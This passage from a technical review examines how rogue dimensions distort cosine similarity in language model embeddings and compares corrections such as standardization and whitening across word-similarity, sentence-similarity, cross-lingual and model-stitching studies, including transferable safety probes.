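*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units that respond to grammar. The drops in accuracy they caused correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models, including Llama and Mistral, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) reports that late in training, many of the largest activations come mostly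 from a mean shared across tokens.

The choice of mean matters too. Sun and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its average at the token where it occurs, which was about 2,557 for the largest. If one token in a hundred had that large value, the coordinate's average over all tokens would be about 26. Replacing 2,557 with 26 would be almost the same as setting it to zero. Their result therefore doesn't show that a model would still work with the coordinate set to its overall mean at every position.

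Macocco and colleagues did not test replacing the outlier dimensions with their mean values. Since these dimensions act like a constant, doing so might recover much of the lost accuracy. The experiment would show how much of the 5-to-18-point loss comes from removing the constant alone.

### Useful to the network, misleading for similarity

A dimension can help a network predict text and still distort a measure of similarity in meaning, because the network and the measure use the embedding differently. The network multiplies the embedding by output weights. Depending on those weights, a large coordinate can make "the" a more likely prediction, cancel against other coordinates or have no effect. Cosine similarity multiplies one embedding by another, so a coordinate that favours "the" and has the same large value in both makes unrelated passages look alike.

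*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* makes a related point about hubs, which are items that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubs are often a nuisance in analyses based on distance. But when a language model compares a context with its possible next tokens, the frequent tokens that become hubs are reasonable candidates. Whether a pattern is useful or misleading therefore depends on which vectors are compared.

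Raw cosine may therefore be unreliable even if the model uses a rogue dimension. The dimension may also contain information worth comparing even if ablating it barely changes the model's predictions.

Deleting a dimension inside a running network is much riskier than rescaling it. Later layers can compensate for rescaling if their weights change to match, but they cannot recover the original values of a dimension that is always set to zero. Anchor lists avoid this risk because researchers compute them from finished embeddings.

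Deleting the most variable coordinate from the fine-tuned GPT-2 would discard a value that can be used alone to classify film reviews almost as well as the whole model does, while standardization would keep it.

Standardization is less effective against rare spikes. The coordinate that is 2,557 for one token in a hundred and near 0 for the rest becomes about 9.9 for the rare tokens and −0.1 for the others. If the other 767 coordinates are standardized and uncorrelated, this one coordinate still gives two otherwise unrelated first tokens an expected cosine of about 0.11. That is far below the raw value of nearly 1, but a sample that mixes first tokens with ordinary ones will still show some similarity that comes only from position. Leaving first tokens out of the sample would remove this similarity without deleting a dimension.

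## Tests against human similarity judgments

Standardization, whitening and the other corrections change which inputs come out as similar. To test whether the new similarities reflect meaning better, researchers compare them with human ratings. Annotators rate how similar pairs of words or sentences are, often from 0 to 5, and the researchers calculate the Spearman correlation between these ratings and the model's similarities for the same pairs. The correlation is 1 if the pairs are in the same order by both measures and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

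### Word pairs

Timkey and van Schijndel used four datasets of rated word pairs (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500). People rated these words without context, so Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's embeddings over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. After leaving out words with too few sentences, they had 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs. For each layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, they calculated the correlation between the model's similarity scores and the human ratings, averaged over the four datasets, first with raw cosine and then with four corrections.

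| Correction | Agreement with the ratings | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Standardization | the most consistent improvement | early layers of BERT |
| Centering alone | large gains in most models | final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| All-but-the-top, seven components removed | generally better | final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
| Ranks (Spearman correlation) | better in every layer of every model | gains often smaller than with standardization or all-but-the-top |

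Standardization worked in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where centering failed. In these two layers, the directions with large variance evidently lie on or near the coordinate axes.

The results of all-but-the-top depended heavily on how many components were removed. In RoBERTa's final layer, removing one component gave better agreement with human judgments than removing the recommended seven, so some of the other six probably carried meaning. In GPT-2's final layer, agreement didn't improve significantly however many components were removed, and Timkey and van Schijndel don't explain why.

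After correction, similarities in the late layers agreed with human ratings about as well as those in the middle layers, and sometimes better. Earlier researchers had found little or no correlation between human ratings and similarities in the final layers of these four models. Others had reported that a cosine-based score for machine translation agreed much less with human judges when it used final layers. Many took such results to mean that late layers lose general knowledge of language in order to predict the next word, an interpretation that the corrected similarities call into question.

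Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that late layers keep the meanings of individual words, but that a few rogue dimensions keep raw cosine similarity from reflecting them. The argument is strong because standardization applies the same shift and scaling to every embedding and doesn't use the human ratings. It can't add information about meaning, so that information must already have been in the embeddings.

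The conclusion applies only to word embeddings averaged over hundreds of sentences. Averaging cancels most of the variation that comes from a word's position or its neighbours, so the test is weak evidence of how well standardization works on a single contextual embedding. Timkey and van Schijndel also didn't repeat the translation experiment with corrected embeddings.

### Nineteen encoders, nineteen measures

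Parupudi tested many more models, including recent ones, in the single-author June 2026 preprint mentioned earlier. Parupudi changed the similarity measure instead of correcting the embeddings. The results still need independent replication.

The 19 encoders have between 22 million and 7 billion parameters. Ten are contrastively trained embedders, built for comparing texts by cosine, and nine are plain language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other measures on seven datasets of sentence pairs. Three datasets have graded similarity ratings, two have yes-or-no paraphrase labels, and two come from natural language inference, where pairs are labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. Parupudi counted "follows" as 1 and everything else as 0. This is a rough stand-in for similarity, because swapping the two sentences can change whether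 one follows from the other but doesn't change their cosine.

Parupudi called an encoder crowded if its most variable coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, and well spread otherwise. Nine encoders were crowded and ten were well spread. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between cosine and the labels, and how much the best alternative measure added.

| Dataset | Task | Cosine, crowded | Gain, crowded | Cosine, well spread | Gain, well spread |
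|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | similarity | 0.479 | 0.087 | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| SICK-R | similarity | 0.500 | 0.042 | 0.774 | 0.002 |
| STS16 | similarity | 0.510 | 0.064 | 0.810 | 0.001 |
| Quora | paraphrase | 0.396 | 0.043 | 0.593 | 0.000 |
| PAWS | paraphrase | 0.142 | 0.030 | 0.236 | 0.000 |
| SNLI | inference | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.458 | 0.002 |
| MultiNLI | inference | 0.153 | 0.053 | 0.489 | −0.001 |

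The best alternative gained an average of only 0.001 on the well-spread encoders, which was not statistically significant, and 0.055 on the crowded ones. Without the two inference datasets, the gain on the crowded encoders was 0.053, so the result doesn't depend on their rough labels.

Choosing the best alternative separately for each encoder and dataset inflates the gain, because the choice uses the labels. But the inflation must be small, since rank correlation alone gained 0.053 on the crowded encoders. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, gained 0.028. Euclidean distance, which squares the differences and so gives large coordinates more weight, did slightly worse than cosine.

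Crowding appears to lower the correlation, and changing the measure recovers only about a fifth of the loss. Cosine's average correlation was 0.324 on the crowded encoders and 0.602 on the well-spread ones, and changing the measure added 0.055 on the crowded ones. Anyone free to choose an encoder would gain far more from a well-spread one than from a different measure.

The share of variance in the most variable coordinate predicted the gain across all 19 encoders, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The rank correlation is safer than the linear correlation of 0.95, which falls to 0.91 without GPT-2. Several encoders belong to the same model family, so they are not independent. When Parupudi averaged them within each of the 11 families, the rank correlation was 0.91.

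The share of variance in the first principal component, which doesn't depend on the axes, predicted the gain almost as well, with a linear correlation of 0.94. The harm therefore seems to come from one dominant direction, whether or not it is a coordinate axis.

Parupudi also considered other explanations for the gain:

- Model size doesn't explain it. Among the encoders with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral gained 0.004.
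- Vector length doesn't explain it either, because rescaling every embedding to length 1 changed the average gain by less than 0.001.
- Alternatives might simply help wherever cosine is poor. With cosine's own score held constant, though, the linear correlation between the gain and the largest coordinate's share of variance was still 0.93.

The evidence on the last point is weaker than the 0.93 suggests, because all but one of the encoders on which cosine performed poorly also had crowded embeddings.

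### Training or geometry?

Nearly all the contrastively trained encoders were well spread and nearly all the plain language models were crowded, so either crowding or training could explain where the alternative measures improved on cosine. Two exceptions help to separate these explanations, because in both the result followed crowding rather than the type of training. E5-Mistral is contrastively trained but crowded, with 2.6% of its variance in one coordinate, and the alternatives improved on cosine. Multilingual BERT is a plain language model but well spread, with at most 0.5% of its variance in any coordinate, and the alternatives didn't help.

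Two exceptions are suggestive but not decisive, and E5-Mistral's embeddings are only moderately crowded. The multilingual BERT result, though, fits the separate finding that the model's final layer has a high average cosine but no dominant coordinate.

E5-large gives further evidence, although Parupudi doesn't single it out. Random pairs of its embeddings have an average cosine of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for BERT, so it is more anisotropic than BERT by the usual measure. But its most variable coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance, compared with BERT's 1.5%, and it is among the models for which no alternative beat cosine by a useful margin. A large offset shared by all embeddings would produce this combination.

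### Removing the dominant directions

A correlation across encoders can't show that the dominant directions cause the problem, so Parupudi tested this more directly by removing each encoder's leading principal components, as in all-but-the-top, and recomputing every score.

| Components removed from crowded encoders | Average correlation of cosine with the labels | Reduction in the alternatives' advantage |
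|---|---|---|
| none | 0.324 | none |
| 1 | 0.364 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.417 | 87% |

Removing five components reduced the alternatives' advantage over cosine by 76%. Cosine improved and the advantage shrank in all nine crowded encoders. With ten components removed, cosine reached 0.417, compared with an average of about 0.379 for the best alternatives on the original embeddings, so removing components helped these encoders more than changing the measure.

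To check whether removing any ten directions would have the same effect, Parupudi also removed ten random ones. This reduced the alternatives' advantage on the crowded encoders only from 0.055 to 0.049. In GPT-2, removing the top ten components cut the advantage from 0.148 to 0.016, but removing ten random directions increased it to 0.21.

Parupudi does not call this a clean causal proof, because removing a direction also removes any other information it contains. In the ten well-spread encoders, removing the top ten components lowered cosine's correlation with the labels by 0.014 on average, so those directions contained useful information. A similar loss in the crowded encoders could be hidden by the larger improvement.

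The gain for GPT-2 seems to conflict with the word-pair results, where all-but-the-top failed in the model's final layer. Among other differences, the word-pair test averaged the embeddings of a single word over many sentences, while Parupudi's test averaged the embeddings of all the words in one sentence. Nobody has run both tests on the same embeddings, so the reason for the different results is unknown. Parupudi also didn't test standardization, which had been the most reliable correction for word pairs.

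### Early results with whitening

Two groups proposed whitening for sentence embeddings within a week of each other in 2021. In *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, Su, Cao and colleagues (2021) justified whitening by pointing out that the usual formula for cosine is correct only if the axes are at right angles and have the same scale. They took the uneven spread of BERT's embeddings as a sign that the axes don't meet this condition. That inference is a heuristic, because points can be unevenly spread even when the axes do meet it.

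They tested whitening on seven datasets of rated sentence pairs. Scores are Spearman correlations multiplied by 100. BERT averaged 63.7 with raw cosine, 67.6 when they estimated the mean and covariance from a separate collection of sentences, and 69.2 when they used the sentences of each test dataset, without the ratings. SBERT, a version of BERT already trained to compare sentences, improved less, from 75.0 to 76.8 with the separate collection and 76.6 with the test sentences.

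Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, found much the same result in four models on the same seven datasets. They summed each model's first-layer and last-layer embeddings before whitening.

| Model | Average, raw | Average, whitened | SICK, raw | SICK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.97 | 67.76 | 63.75 | 60.28 |
| RoBERTa | 59.53 | 67.72 | 60.75 | 59.56 |
| DistilBERT | 64.12 | 68.30 | 63.84 | 58.31 |
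| LaBSE | 71.56 | 71.71 | 68.36 | 63.27 |

Whitening barely improved LaBSE, which is trained to place translations of the same sentence close together. Huang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the quality of its embeddings before whitening.

They also describe the improvement from whitening as consistent, but the score on one dataset, SICK, fell for all four models. Su and colleagues also found drops on SICK, though the result depended on which sentences they used to compute the covariance. BERT's score fell from 63.75 to 63.6 with the separate collection and to 60.6 with SICK's own sentences. SBERT's score rose from 74.84 to 76.33 with the separate collection but fell to 72.54 with SICK's own sentences. One possible reason is that SICK's sentences differ most in the directions that matter to its raters, and whitening on those sentences reduces these directions to the same variance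 as all the others.

Another of Su and colleagues' results supports the concern that whitening enlarges noise. When they kept only the 256 directions with the largest variance and dropped the other 512, whitened BERT's average score on the test sentences rose slightly, from 69.2 to 69.9, and its score on SICK rose from 60.6 to 62.2.

### Corrections across languages

Multilingual models can also be tested on pairs of sentences in different languages. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* compares three corrections for XLM-R, multilingual BERT and the multilingual S-BERT model described earlier. The first sets outlier dimensions to zero. The second, called cluster-based isotropy enhancement, groups the embeddings into clusters, centers each cluster and removes its leading principal components. The third is ZCA whitening, the form of whitening that changes the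 original coordinates as little as possible.

One task, Tatoeba, is to find the English translation of a sentence among about 1,000 candidates by cosine similarity. It covers 36 languages and uses embeddings from layer 8. The other task is to match human similarity ratings for sentence pairs in two languages. Its scores are Pearson correlations, and the table shows the scores for Arabic and English.

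| Model and correction | Translations found | Correlation with ratings, Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, none | 50.4% | 0.114 |
| XLM-R, cluster-based | 69.0% | 0.316 |
| XLM-R, whitening | 70.0% | 0.355 |
| Multilingual BERT, none | 37.5% | 0.200 |
| Multilingual BERT, cluster-based | 45.8% | 0.250 |
| Multilingual BERT, whitening | 45.1% | 0.208 |
| S-BERT, none | 85.2% | 0.772 |
| S-BERT, cluster-based | 86.4% | 0.722 |
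| S-BERT, whitening | 87.4% | 0.745 |

Setting XLM-R's largest outlier dimension, coordinate 588, to zero raised the model's accuracy at finding translations only from 50.4% to 53.0%, even though this coordinate contributes most of the average cosine in that layer. A gain this small would be expected if the coordinate acts mostly as a constant offset. Setting 18 large dimensions to zero raised accuracy to 60.1%, still well below the accuracy with whitening.

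Some of whitening's extra benefit probably has little to do with rogue dimensions. In plots of XLM-R's embeddings, Arabic and Bengali sentences were each almost separate from English ones. The corrections reduced this separation. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points for Arabic and Bengali but only by about 5 for German, which the model already handled well.

S-BERT became slightly better at finding translations, but both corrections lowered its agreement with human ratings in all four bilingual test sets. Even after whitening, XLM-R scored far below uncorrected S-BERT on both tasks. The uneven spread of embeddings therefore explains only part of the gap between a plain language model and one trained to compare sentences.

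### Fine-tuned encoders and classification

Later work confirms that whitening helps plain language models more reliably than fine-tuned ones. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) tested five versions of whitening on eight models in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*. On sentence pairs rated by people, whitening helped BERT and LLaMA but not SimCSE, the AnglE embedders or OpenAI's embedding model. They conjecture that whitening works only before fine-tuning. SBERT is a partial exception, since it is fine-tuned but still gained slightly in Su and colleagues' tests.

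Whitening did more damage on classification. Forooghi and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the embeddings for tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Whitening lowered the average accuracy of each of the eight models over seven datasets. BERT fell from 79.5% to 76.3%, OpenAI's model from 84.5% to 77.3%, and LLaMA from 81.5% to 66.2%. They report a decline in every model on every dataset, but their results include one tiny increase, from 82.66% to 82.80%.

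Part of this decline may come from the small datasets rather than from whitening itself. LLaMA's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, but the CR dataset has only 3,777 sentences. When there are fewer sentences than coordinates, exact whitening can make all the sentences equally dissimilar. LLaMA's accuracy on CR fell from 90.4% to 60.8%. On the same dataset, models with 768 coordinates lost about 4 points, the model with 1,536 lost 10, and those with 4,096 lost between 21 and 30. Forooghi and colleagues note that the loss grows with the number of coordinates but don't connect it to the number of examples.

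The smaller losses need another explanation. Whitening fitted on enough examples is an invertible linear map, so a linear classifier could undo it by choosing different weights. Whitening preserves the information but makes it harder to learn from limited data, because noisy directions then influence training as much as informative ones.

Whitening does better in code search, at least in a milder form. In *Isotropy Matters*, Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024) used cosine similarity to match comments with the code they describe, and softened the whitening by adding a small constant to the variance in every direction, much as shrinkage does. The best setting raised the mean reciprocal rank of Code Llama, a plain language model, from 0.047 to 0.523 on Ruby code. A fine-tuned CodeBERT rose from 0.547 to 0.622. CodeT5+, which already had contrastive training, gained at most 0.007 in the six main programming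 languages.

The added constant made a large difference in some cases. On Go, full whitening left the original CodeBERT at 0.002, while the milder form brought it to about 0.25. Diera and colleagues write that full whitening lowered the fine-tuned CodeBERT's scores on most datasets, but in their appendix that model scores higher with full whitening than with no whitening in five of six languages. Their results are therefore better evidence for mild whitening than against full whitening.

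*Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) also reports better document retrieval with whitening for three embedding models on two datasets. The method sorts documents into a tree of categories, so much of the benefit may come from a better tree rather than better cosine similarities.

### Ratings as a standard for meaning

Human ratings are one standard of semantic structure among several, and the datasets don't all measure the same thing. SICK measures how related two sentences are, while SimLex-999 is meant to measure the similarity of two words separately from their association. "Coffee" and "cup" are related but not similar. A correction can bring a model closer to one kind of judgment and further from the other, which may partly explain why results on SICK so often go against the trend.

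A correction can also improve agreement with ratings while discarding useful information. Whitening improved LLaMA's scores on rated sentence pairs but lowered its classification accuracy by 15 points. The ratings also don't measure what the network itself uses. For example, deleting the large final-layer coordinates that favour common words could improve agreement with ratings but remove something the model needs for its predictions.

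Finally, Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the similarities. If one encoder gives three pairs cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives the same pairs 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, both have the same Spearman correlation with any set of human ratings. But a classifier that takes relative representations as input uses the cosine values themselves, so one trained on the first encoder's values would perform badly on the second's.

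## Stitching experiments with standardized or whitened anchors

Two studies test corrected embeddings in stitching experiments. One standardizes the embeddings before computing cosines. The other whitens them and reports much larger gains, but it also changes the anchors, so the gains are harder to attribute to whitening alone.

### Standardized anchors across languages

In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues predicted the one-to-five star ratings of Amazon reviews in English and French, using only 1% of the reviews. For each language, they fine-tuned a pretrained RoBERTa encoder together with a one-layer linear classifier. The anchors were 768 English texts and their translations by Google Translate. They then joined each encoder to the other language's classifier.

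The table gives the average error in stars over five runs.

| Encoder | Classifier | Plain cosine | Standardized cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| English | French | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| French | French | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| French | English | 0.73 | 0.58 |

With standardized cosines, an encoder's results barely changed with the classifier it was joined to. With ordinary coordinates, the English encoder joined to the French classifier had an error of 1.32 stars and an accuracy of 25%, close to guessing.

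Even without stitching, plain cosine gave the English encoder an F1 score of only 23.5 with its own classifier, compared with 60.3 for standardized cosine and 58.3 for ordinary coordinates. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed and false labels.) Switching to the French classifier did not increase the error. In this experiment, standardization therefore seems to help mostly by making the anchor lists usable at all, and less by making the two encoders' lists agree.

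A likely reason is that raw cosines between RoBERTa embeddings lie close together, which leaves a single linear layer little to learn from in a small dataset. In their own text-classification tests, Moschella and colleagues had more data and a deeper classifier, which may explain why plain cosine worked better for them.

For the French encoder with the English classifier, standardization raised F1 from 31.2 to 50.1 and accuracy by about 9 points. For the English encoder with the French classifier, the reported gains are 25 points in F1 and 40 in accuracy, but these are probably swapped. If accuracy had started 40 points lower, an average error of 0.80 would mean that almost every wrong prediction was off by exactly one star.

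García-Castellanos and colleagues also tested a topological loss, a training penalty that encourages reviews with the same rating to form compact clusters. Straight lines connect the embeddings in each class in the shortest network, and the penalty applies to every line whose length differs from a target. Applying the penalty only to the embeddings, or only to the anchor lists, worsened performance. Applying it to both raised F1 by 0.7 for the French encoder with the English classifier and by 1.1 for the reverse pairing. The first pairing's average error rose very slightly, and all these changes are about as large as the variation between runs. Standardization accounts for nearly all the improvement over plain cosine.

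The experiment has no condition with centering alone, so it cannot separate the effect of the offset from that of uneven variance. García-Castellanos and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoders with each similarity measure in place, but did not measure whether RoBERTa's rogue dimensions remained after fine-tuning.

### Learned anchors and whitened inner products

Svendsen and colleagues changed both parts of the relative representation. They replaced cosine with the whitened inner product, using the shrinkage described earlier, and replaced randomly chosen anchors with learned mixtures of data points. A learned anchor might be 50% of one image's embedding, 30% of a second and 20% of a third. In matrix form,

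A = PX

where each row of X is the embedding of one input from a shared support set, and each row of P contains the weights for one anchor. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Every encoder uses the same P with its own X, so anchor 17 is the same mixture of the same inputs in every space.

Training adjusts P to bring the anchors near cluster centres, point them in different directions and give them a length of about 1 after whitening. A further term, which needs at least two encoders, rewards matching anchor lists for the same input. Svendsen and colleagues never trained P on the encoder they were testing, although that encoder still had to embed the support set.

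The image experiments used CIFAR-100, with its labels grouped into 20 categories, and compared three vision transformers (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-R50) and RexNet, a convolutional network. The text task was to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative in five languages, with a different pretrained model for each language. The scores below are F1 with 300 anchors, averaged over six runs. The last column is for the version of P trained on several encoders.

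| Encoder | Classifier | Own classifier, ordinary coordinates | Own classifier, random anchors and cosine | Stitched, random anchors and cosine | Stitched, learned anchors and whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | RexNet | 90.3 | 87.9 | 71.1 | 88.1 |
| RexNet | ViT-S | 81.6 | 76.8 | 56.7 | 78.6 |
| ViT-B | RexNet | 93.2 | 91.5 | 77.7 | 91.6 |
| French | German | 93.8 | 92.1 | 67.4 | 92.2 |
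| English | Chinese | 90.3 | 87.7 | 71.7 | 88.3 |
| Chinese | English | 88.4 | 87.1 | 81.2 | 86.9 |

Here the mismatch between encoders caused most of the loss. With the French encoder and its own classifier, changing from ordinary coordinates to cosines lowered the score by less than 2 points, but switching to the German classifier lowered it by another 25. The French anchor lists evidently contained the reviews' sentiment, but in a form the German classifier could not use. In the star-rating experiment, by contrast, plain cosine failed before any stitching.

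Across all 20 pairings of different languages, the F1 scores ranged from 67 to 81 with random anchors and cosine, and from 86 to 92 with the new method. The French encoder had the lowest scores with cosine and the highest with whitening. It is also the only one of the five built on RoBERTa's design, and RoBERTa has a dominant coordinate in its final layer. Rogue dimensions could explain this pattern, but Svendsen and colleagues did not measure the coordinates of any of these encoders.

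They also trained four autoencoders on handwritten digits, deliberately stretching the embeddings unevenly during training. When a decoder trained on one autoencoder's anchor lists was given another's, the digits it produced were unrecognizable with random anchors and cosine similarity but clear with learned anchors and whitening. Uneven stretching can therefore accompany the kind of failure that whitening is meant to prevent, although this comparison also changed the anchors.

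### Retrieval between small language models

The largest gains came from a test without a classifier. Svendsen and colleagues generated 3,300 English sentences from templates and took each sentence's last-token embedding from GPT-2, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Gemma 3 1B. They used each sentence's anchor list from one model to search for the same sentence among another model's anchor lists. The table shows how often the correct sentence ranked first or in the top five.

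| Search from | Search in | Cosine, first | Cosine, top five | Whitened, first | Whitened, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | TinyLlama | 1.7% | 6.1% | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| TinyLlama | Gemma 3 1B | 9.9% | 28.3% | 87.6% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 | 0.33% | 1.6% | 81.6% | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 medium | 0.33% | 1.67% | 83.4% | 97.4% |

As in the other tables, "cosine" means random anchors with plain cosine and "whitened" means learned anchors with the whitened inner product.

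The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 300 sentences, where random guessing would rank the right sentence first 0.33% of the time and in the top five 1.67% of the time. The search from Gemma to GPT-2 medium gave exactly these values in every run, as would happen if every Gemma sentence retrieved the same five GPT-2 medium sentences.

An offset in the anchor lists could produce this result. Write a list from the first model as m + p, where m is that model's average list and p is what distinguishes the sentence. Write a list from the second model as n + s in the same way. Their dot product is

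(m + p) · (n + s) = m · n + p · n + m · s + p · s

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every candidate. The third ranks the candidates the same way for every query, so only the fourth can raise a candidate's score for matching the query. If m is much larger than p, the third term determines the ranking, and dividing by the lengths to get cosine similarity doesn't make the ranking depend on the query. Subtracting each model's average list removes the third term. Svendsen and colleagues did not try this, so subtraction alone might have produced some of the improvement from 1.7% to 95.7%.

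TinyLlama's embeddings have 2,048 coordinates, so their covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries, which must be estimated from at most 3,300 sentences. These sentences follow templates, so they probably vary in far fewer directions than ordinary text. That would leave the variance close to zero in many directions and make the result depend heavily on shrinkage.

A sample that is too small can also make retrieval look better than it is. Without shrinkage, a sentence's whitened score with itself would account for about 62% of the sum of squared scores in its row. If that sentence is part of a learned anchor, its score on the anchor rises in every model, even if the models arrange the sentences differently. The published description doesn't specify whether the test sentences contributed to the anchors or the covariances. Excluding them from both would rule out this inflation.

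### Changing one part at a time

Svendsen and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effect of the anchors from that of the similarity measure. They combined random or learned anchors with cosine similarity or the whitened inner product, and repeated the comparison with different numbers of anchors.

| | Random anchors | Learned anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | the baseline | about the same accuracy |
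| Whitened inner product | better retrieval, but often lower accuracy than the baseline | best accuracy at every number of anchors |

Whitening with random anchors often did worse on classification than plain cosine. This suggests that rogue dimensions are not the only problem or that whitening is not enough to fix them, since otherwise this combination should have produced most of the gain.

Svendsen and colleagues tentatively suggest that some random anchors lie close to the mean embedding. The whitened inner product depends on vector length, so these anchors would give small scores that are sensitive to noise. The paper does not report the anchors' lengths.

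A simple calculation counts against it. After exact whitening, 768-dimensional embeddings have an average squared length of 768 and a typical length of about 28. If the whitened coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the lengths have a standard deviation of only 0.7, and practically no embedding is close to the mean embedding. The lengths of real embeddings vary more, and shrinkage changes the numbers, but very short anchors should still be rare.

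The learned anchors also make this explanation difficult, because training pushes them to a length of about 1. The entries of their lists have a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.2. Under exact whitening this standard deviation equals the anchor's length, which suggests that training succeeded. The anchors that work best are therefore the ones closest to the mean.

Another possible explanation is that whitening enlarges details that random anchors contain and averaged anchors mostly lack. In the earlier example, suppose that the 100 informative directions separate the image categories and the 668 weak, noisy ones record details of individual images. Whitening with Svendsen and colleagues' shrinkage then raises the details' share of the variance in dot products with a random anchor from 0.07% to 37%. If the anchor is instead the average of 50 images that have the same values in the 100 category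 directions but unrelated details, the share after whitening is about 1%.

This would also explain why whitening with random anchors improved retrieval but often lowered accuracy, since details shared by two encoders help identify a particular image but not its category. The explanation is untested, but one could check it by whitening only the directions with the largest variance, or by using averages of randomly chosen images as anchors.

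Learned anchors may have failed with cosine because the training goals suit whitening, and three of the four apply to whitened embeddings. The goals also place the anchors close to the mean, so if the embeddings have a large offset, all the learned anchors point in almost the same direction from the origin, and an input has nearly the same cosine with each of them. Centering would remove this problem, because cosine would then not depend on how far an anchor is from the mean.

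### What the comparison leaves out

The results show that learned anchors and whitening work well together, but not that whitening alone repairs relative representations or that a few rogue dimensions caused the original failure. Svendsen and colleagues did not include centering alone or standardization as a baseline, or calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the mismatch.

The two methods also used different amounts of matched data. The baseline needed 300 inputs embedded by every encoder. On CIFAR-100, the learned anchors needed a support set of about 5,000 to 10,000 images before performance levelled off. With that many matched embeddings, a researcher could fit a linear map directly from one encoder's space to the other's, but the paper does not compare its method with such a map.

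Whitening also requires estimating a covariance matrix for each encoder, including any added later. This needs a representative sample of inputs but no labels.

### Anchors in larger language models

Two studies from 2026 use anchors across language models with billions of parameters, and both get useful transfer without whitening.

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) compared Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma models. They centered each model's embeddings on the mean of 300 anchor prompts before taking cosines. They trained a classifier on the lists of anchor cosines from four models to recognize ten kinds of prompt, such as requests likely to be refused, mathematics problems and toxic comments, and tested it on the fifth model. Accuracy averaged 83% when the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, but only 16%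 when it was Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing.

Centering was therefore enough for four of the five models on this task. Kim and Han did not run the same test without centering, so it is unknown whether it was necessary. The number of anchors made little difference. With Mistral as the fifth model, accuracy was 83.2% with 75 anchors and 84.3% with 600.

A leftover offset cannot fully explain the failure on Gemma. Kim and Han also compared behavioral directions, each found by subtracting the average embedding of one group of prompts from that of a contrasting group. The subtraction cancels any offset, but Gemma's directions still matched those of the other four models poorly, with an average cosine of 0.19, compared with 0.79 among those four. Possible explanations include uneven variance and a real difference in what Gemma learned. Standardizing each model on its 300 anchors would be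 an easy way to test whether uneven variance is responsible. Whitening would be much less reliable, because 300 anchors cannot determine the covariance of Gemma's 3,584 coordinates.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) joined the embeddings from all layers of a model into one long vector and, without centering, measured its angle to each anchor's vector. They used these angles to train probes, small classifiers that predict something about the model's behavior, such as whether its answer is unsafe. They then applied each probe unchanged to other models.

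They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. When they used the other models to choose the best source probe, transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of the margin above guessing, depending on the task type. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts for testing safety, the score fell from 94.9% to 86.4%. Ordinary probes transferred between Llama and Mistral models of the same width did no better than chance.

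The difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the near-chance retrieval in small language models. Judging whether an answer is safe takes much less detail than finding one sentence among hundreds. Bakker and Louizos also standardize each entry of the anchor list before a probe uses it, which enlarges small differences between entries that are all close together. Using angles instead of cosines has a similar effect when the cosines are near 1. Cosines of 0.9999 and 0.9998 differ by 0.0001, while their angles, 0.0141 and 0.0200 radians, differ by about 0.006.

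Standardizing the entries of an anchor list, unlike standardizing the embeddings, corrects the average and scale of each similarity only after a rogue dimension has affected which inputs come out as similar. It can still make a large difference. When Bakker and Louizos used the source model's averages and scales for the target model, probes with a hidden layer averaged 57.7% on BeaverTails and 62.9% on Toxic-chat, a second safety dataset. Computing the averages and scales from the target model's anchors instead raised these scores to 76.5% and 78.0%, but changed the scores of linear probes by at most about one point.

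They also tested directly whether different models preserve the angles between inputs. They hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them across two models using only the angles between anchors. On average they matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. For models from different families, the figure was 10.3% on BeaverTails and 5.3% on Toxic-chat. Raw angles therefore have some structure in common across models but are far from exactly preserved.

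Transfer sometimes failed completely. Transferred probes that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 52.4% on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model's own anchor lists reached 78.7%, so the lists did contain the information. Bakker and Louizos did not examine individual coordinates, so the role of rogue dimensions in this failure is unknown.

Other recent work changes the anchors but still uses cosine similarity. *ReLATE* (2026), for example, learns separate anchors for images and text from matched pairs, then represents both by their cosine similarities to those anchors.

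### The missing experiment

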